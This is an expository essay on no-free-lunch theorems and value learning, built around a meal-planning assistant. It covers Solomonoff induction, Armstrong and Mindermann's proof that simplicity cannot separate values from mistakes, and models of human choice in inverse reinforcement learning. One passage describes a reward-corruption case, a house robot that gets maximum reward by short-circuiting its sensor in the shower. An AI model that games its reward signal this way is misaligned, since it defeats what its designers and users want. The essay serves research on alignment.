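Some no-free-lunch results don't need any weighting of the possibilities. For any learner, there is a situation in which it does badly and another learner does well, so no algorithm that works from data alone can be best in every situation. If rule 2 is true of Ana, the assistant that predicts by the no-meat rule gets all three missing meals wrong, while one that happens to predict by rule 2 gets them all right.

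Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, proves stronger results of this kind for endless sequences of zeros and ones. Suppose the assistant predicts before every dinner whether Ana will eat meat, and succeeds if it makes only finitely many mistakes. Any prediction method then succeeds on only countably many sequences (they could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on) and fails on uncountably many. This is because once a method stops making mistakes, its predictions determine the rest of the sequence. Each success therefore corresponds to a finite opening stretch, and there are only countably many of those. Every method also has what Belot calls an "evil twin", which succeeds only where the first method fails. One example is a method that always predicts the opposite of the first.

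The problem remains even if the only sequences that matter in practice are those a computer could generate. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed how to defeat any prediction program by running it and making each next item the opposite of what it predicts. A computer can generate the resulting sequence, so another program can predict it perfectly. One can even build a program that learns this sequence and everything the first program could, but the same method defeats the new program too.

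Belot describes failures as "incomparably more common" than successes. That is true of the number of possible sequences, but we can infer little from it about how often an assistant will fail, because a count of possibilities doesn't determine their probabilities. The same applies to Arvan's infinitely many misaligned functions. Ana's eating pattern may well belong to the countable set of patterns that can be described in a finite number of words, and nothing suggests that she chooses her dinners to make her app fail.

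### What learning guarantees promise

Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain how textbooks can contain theorems about learners that work, even if no learner is best everywhere. They distinguish an algorithm from the model that someone gives it. A model here is a set of rules or a prior, so it carries an inductive bias. Many standard algorithms need both data and a model as input. We can show that such an algorithm makes good use of whichever model it is given, though not that it works well whatever the truth is.

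Their main example is empirical risk minimisation, which picks the rule in the model that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. Suppose that the model contains *N* rules and the algorithm sees *n* cases, each drawn independently from the same source. The error of the rule it picks will on average exceed that of the best rule in the model by no more than

√(ln *N* / 2*n*)

This error covers new cases from the same source, including repeats of meals already seen. With 100 meals, the limit is about 9.5 percentage points for the narrow assistant's six rules and about 16.7 for all 256 rules. An algorithm that picked the rule with the most mistakes would approach the worst rule in the model instead of the best, so in this sense the usual method is clearly better than its opposite.

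The guarantee doesn't show that the best rule in the model is any good. Another user, Ben, might want food that is spicy or hot but not both. Each of the narrow assistant's six rules is right about four of the eight kinds of meal. If Ben is offered all eight kinds equally often, the assistant will settle on a rule that is no better than a coin toss, and the guarantee will still hold. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) argues that learning theory can justify an algorithm relative to a model but provides no absolute justification for any model.

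The choice of model therefore needs a justification from elsewhere, such as knowledge about diets, which itself rests on earlier inferences with their own assumptions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that this may lead to an endless regress. They draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober, who accused Hume of confusing two claims. The first is that every inference from experience needs some assumption. The second is that every such inference needs the same assumption, such as the uniformity of nature. Only the first follows from the no-free-lunch theorems. Ana's assistant can rely on an assumption about meat and Ben's on one about spice and temperature, and learning in general requires neither.

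The theorems also don't distinguish fair assumptions from unfair ones. The no-meat rule and a guess based on Ana's name both go beyond her record, and averaged over all targets, they do equally well on unseen meals. So lack of support from the data is not an objection to either. Any criticism of the guess based on her name has to be about something else, such as its accuracy or how it treats her.

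### The case for a universal bias

Ebtekar and colleagues hope to avoid choosing a new model for each problem. They start from Solomonoff induction, a method that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It treats every possible computer program as a predictor, gives shorter programs more weight, and combines their predictions by Bayes' rule. Its strength comes from a general fact about such mixtures. Suppose that a predictor loses one bit if it gave a probability of 1/2 to what then happened, two bits if it gave 1/4, and so on. Over any sequence, however long, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of any predictor in it by at most

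log₂(1 / the predictor's weight)

If the mixture gives a predictor a weight of 1/1,024, the mixture never falls more than 10 bits behind that predictor. But a predictor that is short in one programming language may be long in another, and so get a tiny weight. The paper deals with this by giving the programs access to everything the learner already has, which it calls the learner's "information vantage point". With access to the web, for instance, a short command can fetch the text of *Hamlet*. The paper proves that a rival can do substantially better than this version of Solomonoff induction only if the rival's code contains information about the data that the learner didn't have.

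This strong result shows only that no realistic alternative would have been much better, not that the predictions will be accurate. No computer can run the method exactly, although the paper cites some evidence that large AI models roughly approximate it. Access to existing information also has a drawback for someone like Ana. If the web is full of remarks about what Mexicans eat, a program that uses them is as short as one that uses facts about vegetarians. Her later choices will correct a false stereotype, but the assistant may serve her badly until they do.

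The guarantee also covers only predictions of what the learner will observe, and predicting when Ana eats cake doesn't show whether she values it. Supervised learning has the same limit, because it assumes that the labels in the training data are what should be learned. So far the assistant has assumed that Ana wants the meals she eats. Without that assumption, value learning has its own no-free-lunch problem, and according to *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning*, a preference for simplicity doesn't help with it.

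### Must humans choose the bias?

In *The Ethical No-Free-Lunch Principle* (2025), the philosopher Luca Rivelli applies the theorems to machines that learn ethics from data. He argues that people will always have to choose a machine's ethical biases, either before or after it learns. He gives three reasons, which he considers independent: Hume's is-ought gap, the no-free-lunch theorems and what he calls the ought-is gap.

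Hume noticed that moral philosophers would describe how things are and then move, without explanation, to how they ought to be. Facts alone don't imply what anyone ought to do unless we add a premise about what is good or right. Rivelli gives the example of a self-driving car that learns from aggressive city drivers to put speed before the safety of pedestrians. He argues that training on ethical writing doesn't supply the missing premise, because a book's claim that lying is wrong is, for the machine, one more fact about what people write. Ethical theories also conflict. If the designers select the texts, they choose the ethics, and if they give the machine all of them, nothing in the data favors one theory.

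Hume's gap is a problem for machines that are supposed to discover what is right, but less of a problem for a value learner. "Ana values animal welfare" is a factual claim that evidence can support. The car may even have learned correctly what those drivers valued. The gap matters when the assistant acts, because it then needs a further premise, such as that it ought to help Ana get what she values. In practice, the people who build the app supply that premise, since her meals don't.

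The ought-is gap, a term that Rivelli adapts from the bioethicist Bryan Sisk and his colleagues, is the gap between a general principle and a decision in a particular case. Someone has to work out what the principle requires in that case, and the people affected by the decision have claims of their own. Even if the assistant has learned that Ana cares about animals, it may have to ask her about the chicken grown from cells, and her partner may have a say in what they cook. Rivelli considers this the weakest of his three reasons, since machines that keep learning from their surroundings could partly overcome the gap. This reason also doesn't show that anyone has to choose a bias. Ana's answer gives the assistant more evidence, which it still needs assumptions to interpret.

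Rivelli's remaining reason is the no-free-lunch theorems, which he says prove that effective learning requires human choices. He cites only Wolpert and Macready's paper on optimisation. The theorem about supervised learning would be more relevant, but it doesn't support his conclusion either. The theorems contain nothing about humans. They imply that a learner that beats chance on unseen cases has a bias that suits those cases, but not which bias that is or where it came from.

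Biases can arise without anyone choosing them. Rats, for example, connect sickness with food, though nobody designed them to. Ebtekar and colleagues describe a toy model of evolution in which each creature computes a fixed function and survives only while its answers are right. If the first creatures are a uniform sample of all functions, the survivors do no better than chance on the next test. If simple functions are more common at the start, the survivors do better. Chemistry could supply this bias if molecules formed simple circuits more often than complex ones. Engineers built the language models that Goldblum and colleagues tested, but the models' preference for simple sequences was there before any training, and nobody had to add it deliberately.

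Rivelli's principle allows for implicit choices, so he could answer that people implicitly choose a machine's biases when they choose its design and data. But then the principle is true of every machine that people build, whatever the theorems imply, and it no longer shows that anyone deliberated about the bias or even knew of it. An engineer may pick a network because it runs quickly and discover its bias about names like Ana's only years later.

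His best example is a choice that people can make knowingly. A hospital uses a program to mark patients as high-risk, and someone has to set the probability threshold. A threshold of 80% avoids false alarms and saves money, but it misses more patients in the early stages of illness. Rivelli is right that this is an ethical decision, though it looks technical, and he recommends that developers publicly document and justify such choices. That is good advice, but by Hume's own argument it can't follow from a theorem. It rests on the premise that people who make decisions affecting patients owe them an explanation.

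## Is a preference for simple explanations enough?

Suppose Ana eats fruit for dessert every Monday and cake every Friday. She has said she wants to avoid cake, but an assistant that could predict all her desserts still wouldn't know whether the cake was a lapse or a treat. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that any behaviour fits any set of values, even if the learner knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. They also argue that Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, doesn't lead the learner to the right values.

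### Values, planners and policies

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes everything that comes between valuing something and doing it, such as skill, forgetfulness and temptation, so it need not be rational. If π is the person's policy, then

*p*(*R*) = π

A planner *p* and a reward function *R* are compatible with a policy π if together they produce it. The value learner observes only π and has to find *p* and *R*, like someone who is told that two numbers add up to 10 and has to say what they are.

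The paper gives the learner perfect knowledge of the policy. This removes the difficulty behind Goodman's riddle and the no-free-lunch theorems for prediction, because there are no unseen cases left. The paper's first theorem describes a different difficulty:

For every policy π and every reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* such that *p*(*R*) = π.

To prove it, let *p* be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. Someone with this planner could value anything and would still behave the same way.

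Suppose Ana's reward function gives a 0 or a 1 to each of the four combinations of day and dessert. There are then 2⁴ = 16 possible reward functions. She can have either dessert on either day, so there are four possible policies. A planner assigns one of the four policies to each of the 16 reward functions, so there are 4¹⁶ planners, or about 4.3 billion. For any given reward function, exactly a quarter of the planners map it to the policy of fruit on Monday and cake on Friday.

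A Bayesian who wants to know how well a reward function explains Ana's behaviour has to add up the contributions of all these planners:

P(π | *R*) = Σ P(π | *R*, *p*) × P(*p*), where the sum runs over every planner *p*

Her behaviour doesn't supply the last term, the prior probability of each planner. If the assistant gives all planners the same probability, P(π | *R*) is 1/4 for every reward function, and the assistant learns nothing about her values from her complete policy.

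Some other ambiguities are less serious. Doubling all of Ana's rewards or adding 3 to each wouldn't change how she ranks her options. Others disappear with more varied observations. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a reward function that fits any behaviour perfectly, which is the logarithm of the probability that the person takes each action. If Ana had fruit on only 80% of Mondays, fruit on Monday would get log 0.8 and cake log 0.2. These numbers can be wrong because they combine the reward she gets from a dessert now with the rewards she expects to follow from it. But the paper cites a proof that observing her in two sufficiently different environments would reveal the real rewards, up to a constant.

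That proof assumes a planner under which people choose rationally, apart from some random variation. Without such an assumption, adding more environments doesn't help, because the policy already covers them all.

A learner can infer more if it assumes more about the planner. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who are still finding out what they like. Suppose the assistant assumes only that Ana's average loss, compared with always choosing her best option, shrinks towards zero. It can then do well by predicting that her favourite is whatever she chose last, but no method can guarantee a good estimate of how much she values each option. If it also assumes a particular formula linking an option's value to the probability that she chooses it, it can estimate those values from how often she picks each option.

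The philosopher David Lewis reached a similar conclusion about beliefs and desires, arguing that someone's choices and sensory evidence will always underdetermine both. Elliott, in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, argues that Lewis was right, although many people take theorems by Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage to show that sufficiently orderly choices do determine what a person believes and wants.

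### How wrong could the assistant be?

If the assistant can't tell what Ana values, it might look for a safe policy that does fairly well whatever her values are. Armstrong and Mindermann rule this out with a theorem from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017). The theorem is about regret, the difference between the reward an agent could have earned and the reward it earned.

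Suppose that the assistant orders Ana's desserts for both days. Let *R* give each dessert a number from 0 to 1, and let *R*⁻ be the reverse of *R*, so that a dessert worth 0.8 under *R* is worth 0.2 under *R*⁻. An order that earns a total of *G* under *R* earns 2 − *G* under *R*⁻. If *M* is the highest total that any order could earn under *R* and *m* is the lowest, the regrets are:

- under *R*: *M* − *G*
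- under *R*⁻: (2 − *m*) − (2 − *G*) = *G* − *m*

The two regrets add up to *M* − *m*, so at least one is half of that or more. For example, if fruit is worth 1 and cake 0 on both days, *M* is 2 and *m* is 0. Whatever the assistant orders, it loses at least 1 of the 2 available points either under this reward function or under its reverse. Tossing a coin for each dessert would lose exactly 1 point on average under both.

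In general, if π is now the policy that the assistant follows, the bound is

max Reg(π, *R*) ≥ ½ × max Reg(π′, *R*)

The maximum on the left runs over all reward functions, and the one on the right over all reward functions and all policies π′. So even the most careful policy has a worst case at least half as bad as that of the worst policy.

Everitt and colleagues studied a different problem, in which a robot's reward signal can be corrupt. In one of their examples, a house robot gets the maximum reward signal whenever it stands in the shower, because water short-circuits its sensor. If any signal could be corrupt, the robot can't tell whether the shower is worthless and baking cakes is good, or the other way round. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), by Armstrong and Mindermann, treats human behaviour as a corrupt signal of this kind, with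 the planner as the source of the corruption. One reviewer for NIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, saw little novelty in this step and advised them to emphasise their result about simplicity.

The bound also holds for much smaller sets of reward functions. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example with two states and two reward functions, each rewarding a different state. No policy can do better than alternating between the states, which loses half of the attainable value under either reward function.

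These are worst cases, and a reward function can be possible without being plausible. The bound is no evidence that Ana hates everything she appears to like. But the assistant still needs some reason to think she doesn't, and more of the same data won't provide one. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves that more data can't help when two possible worlds produce exactly the same records but require different actions. Any procedure that uses only the records will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds, however long the records are.

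The same paper notes that a direct and reliable statement of someone's preferences could break the tie. Ana has made a direct statement about cake. But a policy covers everything she does, including what she says, so a planner that makes people say the opposite of what they want fits her words just as well. The assistant therefore has to assume that her statement is reliable.

### What Kolmogorov complexity measures

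Planners like that one look contrived, and Occam's razor is the usual argument against contrived hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. They consider this the most general version of the razor. A list of a thousand desserts that alternates between fruit and cake has low complexity, since a short program can print "fruit, cake" 500 times.

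A learner can turn this measure into a prior by halving a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit in its shortest program, as Solomonoff induction does. This prior helps with prediction, so one might expect it to favour sensible planners too.

The choice of programming language still matters. For any two languages, their measures for any object differ by at most a fixed constant, because a program in one can include a translator for the other. But that constant can be as large as we like. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the correct account of Ana and every other account takes millions of characters. Occam's razor would then select the correct account, but only because the designer already knew which one it was.

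### Five explanations of two desserts

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy at all. For these they define three simple ingredients:

- The indifferent planner produces π whatever the reward function is.
- The greedy planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The reward function *R*<sub>π</sub> gives 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else.

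They also define the negative of a planner, −*p*, as the planner that treats every reward function as if its signs were reversed, so −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). The negative of the greedy planner always takes the action with the lowest reward. The table shows these pairs for Ana, in comparison with the reading most people would find reasonable, that she values her diet and is sometimes weak-willed.

| Pair | What Ana values | How she chooses | Her mistakes | What to order for Monday and Friday |
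|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | nothing | fruit on Monday and cake on Friday, whatever she values | none | anything |
| Greedy planner, *R*<sub>π</sub> | fruit on Monday, cake on Friday | takes what she values most | none | fruit, cake |
| Anti-greedy planner, −*R*<sub>π</sub> | cake on Monday, fruit on Friday | takes what she values least | both days | cake, fruit |
| Reasonable (*p*, *R*) | her diet, so fruit on both days | takes what she values most, but gives in to cake on Fridays | Friday | fruit, fruit |
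| Reversed (−*p*, −*R*) | cake on both days | takes what she values least, but gives in to cake on Fridays | Monday | cake, cake |

All five pairs predict the same desserts. Nothing matters under the indifferent pair, but an assistant that wants to help Ana could choose any of the four possible orders, depending on which of the other four pairs it accepts.

The degenerate pairs are simple because we can build them from any other pair that fits. Suppose the shortest program for any pair compatible with Ana's whole policy is 10,000 bits long. We can run that program and apply its planner to its reward function to get her policy. A few more instructions turn the policy into a degenerate pair. For the indifferent pair, the planner is "always return this policy" and the reward function is "the reward is always zero". For the greedy pair, the planner is "pick the action with the highest reward"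 and the reward function is "give 1 if the action is the one in the policy, and otherwise 0". The anti-greedy pair needs two minus signs as well. If the extra instructions never take more than 100 bits, all three pairs have a complexity between 10,000 and 10,100 bits, so they are among the simplest explanations of everything Ana does.

Reversing the reasonable pair is even easier. Two minus signs turn (*p*, *R*) into (−*p*, −*R*), and two more turn it back, so the complexities of the two pairs can differ by at most the length of two minus signs. Occam's razor therefore gives us little reason to prefer the view that Ana values her diet over the view that she values its exact opposite and usually fails to get it.

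A few bits can matter. If every extra bit halves the probability, a pair that is 10 bits shorter is 1,024 times as probable. But the theorem doesn't determine which pair is shorter. A language with a command for picking the largest number and none for picking the smallest would probably make the reasonable pair shorter, and a language with only the second command would probably make its reverse shorter. Either way, the preference would come from the language, not from anything Ana did. Goodman raised the same problem for colours with his grue speaker.

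Scientists can usually ignore this sort of ambiguity. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes a theory in which tiny invisible angels push all particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could favour Einstein's theory over this one, but the choice doesn't matter to anyone who only wants predictions. The choice between explanations of a person's preferences does matter, because an AI system may act on the preferences it infers. A comment below the post gives the example of heroin. Since people who try heroin go on to behave as if they want it, a system could conclude that everyone wants heroin and that those who have never tried it are making a mistake.

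### Is the reasonable explanation really complex?

The paper proves its results about degenerate and reversed pairs for what it calls a *c*-reasonable language. In such a language, building these pairs from any compatible pair adds at most *c* bits, where *c* seems intuitively low enough. Common programming languages can build them in a few lines, so the condition is easy to accept, although "low enough" is a matter of judgement.

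A preference for simple explanations could still help if the reasonable pair were the simplest explanation of Ana's behaviour. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, so a search that started with the shortest programs would find the reasonable pair first. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that any reasonable pair is in fact considerably more complex than the simplest pairs. They have no proof, partly because nobody has a formal definition of "reasonable".

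They argue that a reasonable pair must include a lot of detail about human irrationality. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would specify the size of every such bias in every situation. The degenerate pairs contain none of this detail, because in them Ana is either never wrong or always wrong. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* makes the same point, that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than the person's policy does.

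But an explanation can contain more information than the thing it explains and still be the shortest way to produce it. A recipe is shorter than a description of every crumb in a cake, even though it also gives the order of the steps. If Ana's brain weighs her diet against a craving, the shortest program for her behaviour might do so too, and the reasonable pair would then be barely longer than that program.

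The paper's evidence about disagreement is more convincing. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In a 1974 study, people disagreed about which answer to a well-known puzzle about risk was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If two observers divide the same policy into values and mistakes differently, no rule that uses only the policy can agree with both. A particular division therefore contains information about the observer as well as about Ana.

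Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people have thought about rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple method for separating values from mistakes. This is weak evidence, as they admit, because people also watched objects fall for thousands of years before Newton. A better reason to believe the conjecture is that nothing we know about brains suggests that one part holds a complete reward function and another does the planning. If brains aren't divided this way, the shortest program for Ana's behaviour probably isn't either, and adding the division would make it longer.

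The NIPS reviewer who questioned the regret bound also objected that an early draft didn't justify its assumption about complexity, and that its constant might be large. The reviewer found Armstrong and Mindermann's explanation of the assumption convincing and raised the paper's score. Another reviewer complained that the paper had no experiments with people, and that existing methods often perform well enough without recovering the true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that these methods can do well on many well-specified problems. The difficulty arises when a system has to do better than the person it learned from, because it must then decide which parts of their behaviour to improve on.

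### Would another kind of simplicity work?

Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that adding running time to the measure doesn't help rule out the degenerate pairs. The indifferent pair takes hardly longer to run than the policy itself. The greedy pair is slower if its planner has to check every possible action against the policy before choosing one. But it can be almost as fast if the planner can read the reward function's code, because the planner can then detect that the code contains a policy and follow it.

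Measuring the complexity of only one half of the pair fails too. Requiring only a simple reward function selects the zero reward, and requiring only a simple planner selects the greedy planner. Some people have suggested that the two halves should be about equally complex. That would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but a mixture could still fit. For example, Ana might eat fruit on Mondays out of habit, without valuing it, and eat cake on Fridays because she values it. We could keep excluding such pairs, but we would be using our own opinion of Ana to choose which ones.

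Machine-learning engineers use a looser form of Occam's razor called regularisation, which penalises complicated models during training. In a note on Armstrong's earlier version of the argument, the AI researcher Rohin Shah points out that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to every such penalty. He still takes the proof as a sign that regularisation wouldn't be enough.

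### Can the brain or evolution settle it?

A policy describes only what a person does, so evidence about how the brain produces that behaviour might help us choose between competing explanations of it. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which it would. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which only four tens can beat. Bob is betting very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand. She may want his money and have calculated that he is unlikely to hold the tens. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win, and have judged from his manner that he does hold them. Both reward functions lead her to call, even though they are exact opposites in this hand.

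If we could read the program in Alice's head, we might find a step that estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. We would conclude that she wants money. But that conclusion holds only if the part we label "estimate from the cards" really is such an estimate. Unlike some programs, a brain doesn't come with labels, so neuroscientists have to work out what each part represents. Evidence about the brain can help, but it also needs to be interpreted.

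Sometimes even a complete and correctly labelled program isn't enough to show what an agent values. Armstrong describes an agent whose whole program is to keep pressing one of two buttons, and to change buttons whenever an outsider presses a switch. The switch might be like coercive brain surgery, which forces the agent away from what it values. It might equally release the agent from a tiresome obligation, or change which button it enjoys. The same ambiguity arises with advertising. If Ana buys more cake after a month of manipulative advertisements, a system that treats her as rational will conclude that she really likes it.

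A related proposal is to model the mind as several connected parts, such as beliefs, preferences and a mechanism for choosing actions, instead of as a map from situations to behaviour. But the structure alone doesn't determine which part should have which label. We could also assume that preferences change more slowly than beliefs or moods, which would favour Ana's diet over a craving that lasts an evening. That is sensible, but it would misjudge a smoker whose addiction lasts decades and whose wish to quit comes and goes.

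Evolution is another possible source of evidence. Many apparent biases may have been good uses of limited brainpower in our ancestors' environments, and the assistant could use a theory of this kind to work out which planners to expect. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that anyone could do this in practice. They add that it would require human goals to be roughly the same as evolution's, and human goals are not. A taste for sugar probably helped our ancestors survive, but that doesn't show that Ana is wrong to resist it.

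### Why do people agree about each other?

People judge each other's values all the time, and their judgments often agree. Most of Ana's friends would say that she values her diet and gives in on Fridays, and few would suggest that she hates fruit and eats it by mistake. Their agreement looks like a counterexample to the theorem, since they have seen only a small part of her complete policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so people who agree must share assumptions beyond simplicity. They call these normative assumptions. Some might concern which reward functions are likely, for instance that people usually value their health. Others might concern what counts as nearly rational behaviour, for instance that someone who breaks a resolution when tired is making a mistake. The principle of charity, which philosophers use to interpret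 speakers, is another example.

This explanation is convincing, but it leaves open where the assumptions come from. The paper shows that observation and a preference for simplicity aren't enough to produce them. That doesn't prove its broader conclusion that people don't learn them from observation, because a child may start with a few assumptions about other people and use them to learn many more from what adults do and say.

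People can share a false assumption. If all of Ana's friends believed that Mexicans can't resist sweets, they would agree about her cake and might all be wrong. Differences between American and Indian explanations also suggest that people share some normative assumptions only within their own culture.

Armstrong and Mindermann present their theorem as an instance of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", with behaviour as the "is" and the reward function as the "ought". But what Ana values is still a question of fact. Only the standard by which the assistant counts her cake as a mistake is normative. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that assuming people have a utility function, a single scale on which they rank everything, is also a normative commitment, and a false one. If that is right, the equation *p*(*R*) = π already contains an assumption about Ana. She might value both her health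 and her family's Friday cake without having a fixed rate of exchange between them.

Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small set of normative assumptions will be enough, with data supplying the rest. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* suggests that a system which already understands human concepts might need only an instruction to read a collection of psychology research and treat it as roughly true. That instruction is short, but it relies on all the judgements about rationality that the psychologists made.

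Researchers have also tried to learn the planner from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019) found that this could work better than relying on a wrong assumption. However, the approximate planning method that made the learning possible reduced accuracy by more than the learning improved it. In *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues skip the planner and train a neural network to predict rewards directly from behaviour. Their system came close to the maximum score on an existing test with irrational simulated agents and also worked on simulated robot tasks with very poor demonstrations.

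The researchers accept Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, and their method gets around it by using additional information. The method learns from examples of behaviour paired with the correct rewards, and it assumes that new people will behave in the same way as those in the examples. The researchers know the correct rewards for simulated agents because they wrote them. To train such a system on desserts, someone would first have to decide, for many people like Ana, whether the cake was a mistake.

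## What do value learners assume about human choice, and what if it is false?

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to a learner that doesn't know how a person turns values into choices. Most working systems get around it by assuming a behavioural model in advance, usually one in which the person picks the best option apart from some random slips. Ana's Friday cake looks like an exception, since she slips on the same day every week.

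### Four models of choice

The standard models score an action by its long-run value, *Q*\*(*s*, *a*). This is the total reward a person can expect from taking action *a* in situation *s* and choosing as well as possible afterwards. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

Suppose eating cake tonight is worth 1 to Ana tonight and −2 tomorrow, when she regrets it. Fruit is worth 0 on both days, and γ is 0.9 per day. Cake then has a long-run value of 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, and fruit has a long-run value of 0. Under the model of optimal choice, people take only actions with the highest long-run value, so Ana would never eat cake.

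Boltzmann-rational choice allows for mistakes:

P(*a* | *s*) = exp(β*Q*\*(*s*, *a*)) / Σ exp(β*Q*\*(*s*, *a*′)), where the sum runs over every available action *a*′

The number β measures how consistently the person picks the better option. With β = 1, Ana eats cake on 31% of evenings. With β = 5 she does so on about 2%, and with β = 0 she chooses at random and eats it on half of them. Under this model, the worse a mistake is, the less often the person makes it.

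In the maximum causal entropy model, a person values keeping their behaviour unpredictable as well as earning reward. They follow the policy that maximises the expected value of

Σ γ*ᵗ* (*R*ₜ + α*H*ₜ), where the sum runs over every time step *t*

Here *R*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, and *H*ₜ is the entropy of the choice, which is 0 if the person is certain to pick one option and about 0.69 if they toss a coin to choose between two. The weight α sets how much entropy matters. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defend this as a rough picture of people who know they make mistakes. Such people may take a direct train rather than a slightly faster route with connections they could miss.

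For a single choice with no consequences, the entropy model agrees with the Boltzmann model if β = 1/α. The two models differ when a choice affects later options. Suppose Ana picks between a canteen with one dish worth 1 to her and a canteen with three dishes worth 0.8 each. With α and β both 1 and no discounting, the Boltzmann model gives the first canteen a 55% chance, because its best dish is better. The entropy model gives the second canteen a 71% chance, because it offers more good options. If Ana usually goes to the second, a learner that uses the Boltzmann model will conclude that she prefers the food there, but a learner that uses the entropy model need not.

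Skalse and Abate call these three the standard models because most inverse reinforcement learning algorithms assume one of them. Economists study careers and purchases with much the same mathematics, which they call dynamic discrete choice. According to *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), the two fields' formulations yield the same structural model.

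For comparisons between two options, the usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(*u*(A)) / (exp(*u*(A)) + exp(*u*(B)))

Here *u* is the utility, or reward, of each option, and the probability of choosing one option over the other depends only on the difference between their utilities. If A is worth 1 more than B, the chance that someone prefers A is *e*/(*e* + 1), or about 73%. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 5 gives 99.3%. This is the Boltzmann formula with two options and β = 1. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes how developers fit this formula to human judgements of chatbot answers to train the chatbot towards answers that score well.

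### What a true model leaves open

Even if people choose exactly as a model describes, their choices don't fully determine their rewards. For example, they don't determine the scale of those rewards. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves the Boltzmann formula unchanged, so someone with strong preferences who chooses carelessly looks the same as someone with mild preferences who chooses carefully. The Bradley–Terry model avoids this only by convention, defining one unit of utility as the difference at which people choose the higher-utility option 73% of the time.

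Optimal choices reveal much less about how strongly a person prefers one option to another. If Ana always takes fruit, cake could be slightly worse or much worse. Her mistakes show how large the difference is, since choosing cake 31% of the time at β = 1 implies a difference of 0.8. For this reason, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) excludes people who never deviate from the best action.

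A less obvious gap is potential shaping, which moves reward through time. Assign any number Φ(*s*) to each situation and define

*R*′(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

where *s*′ is the situation that follows. It works like a loan that the person repays at exactly the interest rate that γ implies. Ana's cake might be worth −8 tonight and +8 tomorrow, instead of 1 and −2, and its long-run value would still be −8 + 0.9 × 8 = −0.8. She would eat it just as often.

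Reward can also move between the possible results of one action. Suppose a canteen sells a surprise lunch that is equally likely to be soup or curry, and Ana likes it as much as a sandwich worth 1. Soup could be worth 2 and curry 0, or the other way round. Skalse and Abate call this *S*′-redistribution. They prove that under the Boltzmann and entropy models, with a known β or α, the only ambiguities are *S*′-redistribution and potential shaping.

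Neither does any harm while the assistant stays in the environment where it learned, because all the reward functions that fit rank every policy there in the same order. The assistant can therefore pick any of them. Under the optimality model, the reward functions that fit have the same best policies but usually rank the rest differently.

The two accounts of Ana can disagree in new environments. If the canteen starts serving only soup as its surprise, the lunch is worth 2 under one account and nothing under the other. If a bakery invents a cake she won't regret, an assistant that settled on −8 and +8 will keep it from her, although by her own values it's worth 1 more than fruit. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the three models can guarantee good transfer after even a slight change in what actions lead to. The same is true of a slight change in the discount factor, if her actions have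 any effect at all. Reward functions that fitted the old behaviour equally well can rank policies in opposite orders after such a change.

Observing the person in sufficiently different environments, such as canteens with different surprise lunches, helps here too. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that such observations can guarantee transfer even if they don't identify the rewards completely.

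### Which errors can the models tolerate?

Nobody chooses exactly as these formulas describe. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore ask how wrong the formula can be before the inferred values are badly wrong. Let *f* be the behavioural model that the learner assumes and *g* the way the person really chooses. Both turn a reward function into a policy. The learner sees the policy *g*(*R*\*), where *R*\* is the person's true reward function, and looks for a reward function that would produce the same policy under *f*. The model *f* is ε-robust to misspecification with *g* if four conditions hold:

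1. If *f*(*R*₁) = *g*(*R*₂), the distance between *R*₁ and *R*₂ is at most ε.
2. If *f*(*R*₁) = *f*(*R*₂), the distance between *R*₁ and *R*₂ is also at most ε.
3. Every policy that *g* can produce is one that *f* can produce.
4. *f* and *g* are different.

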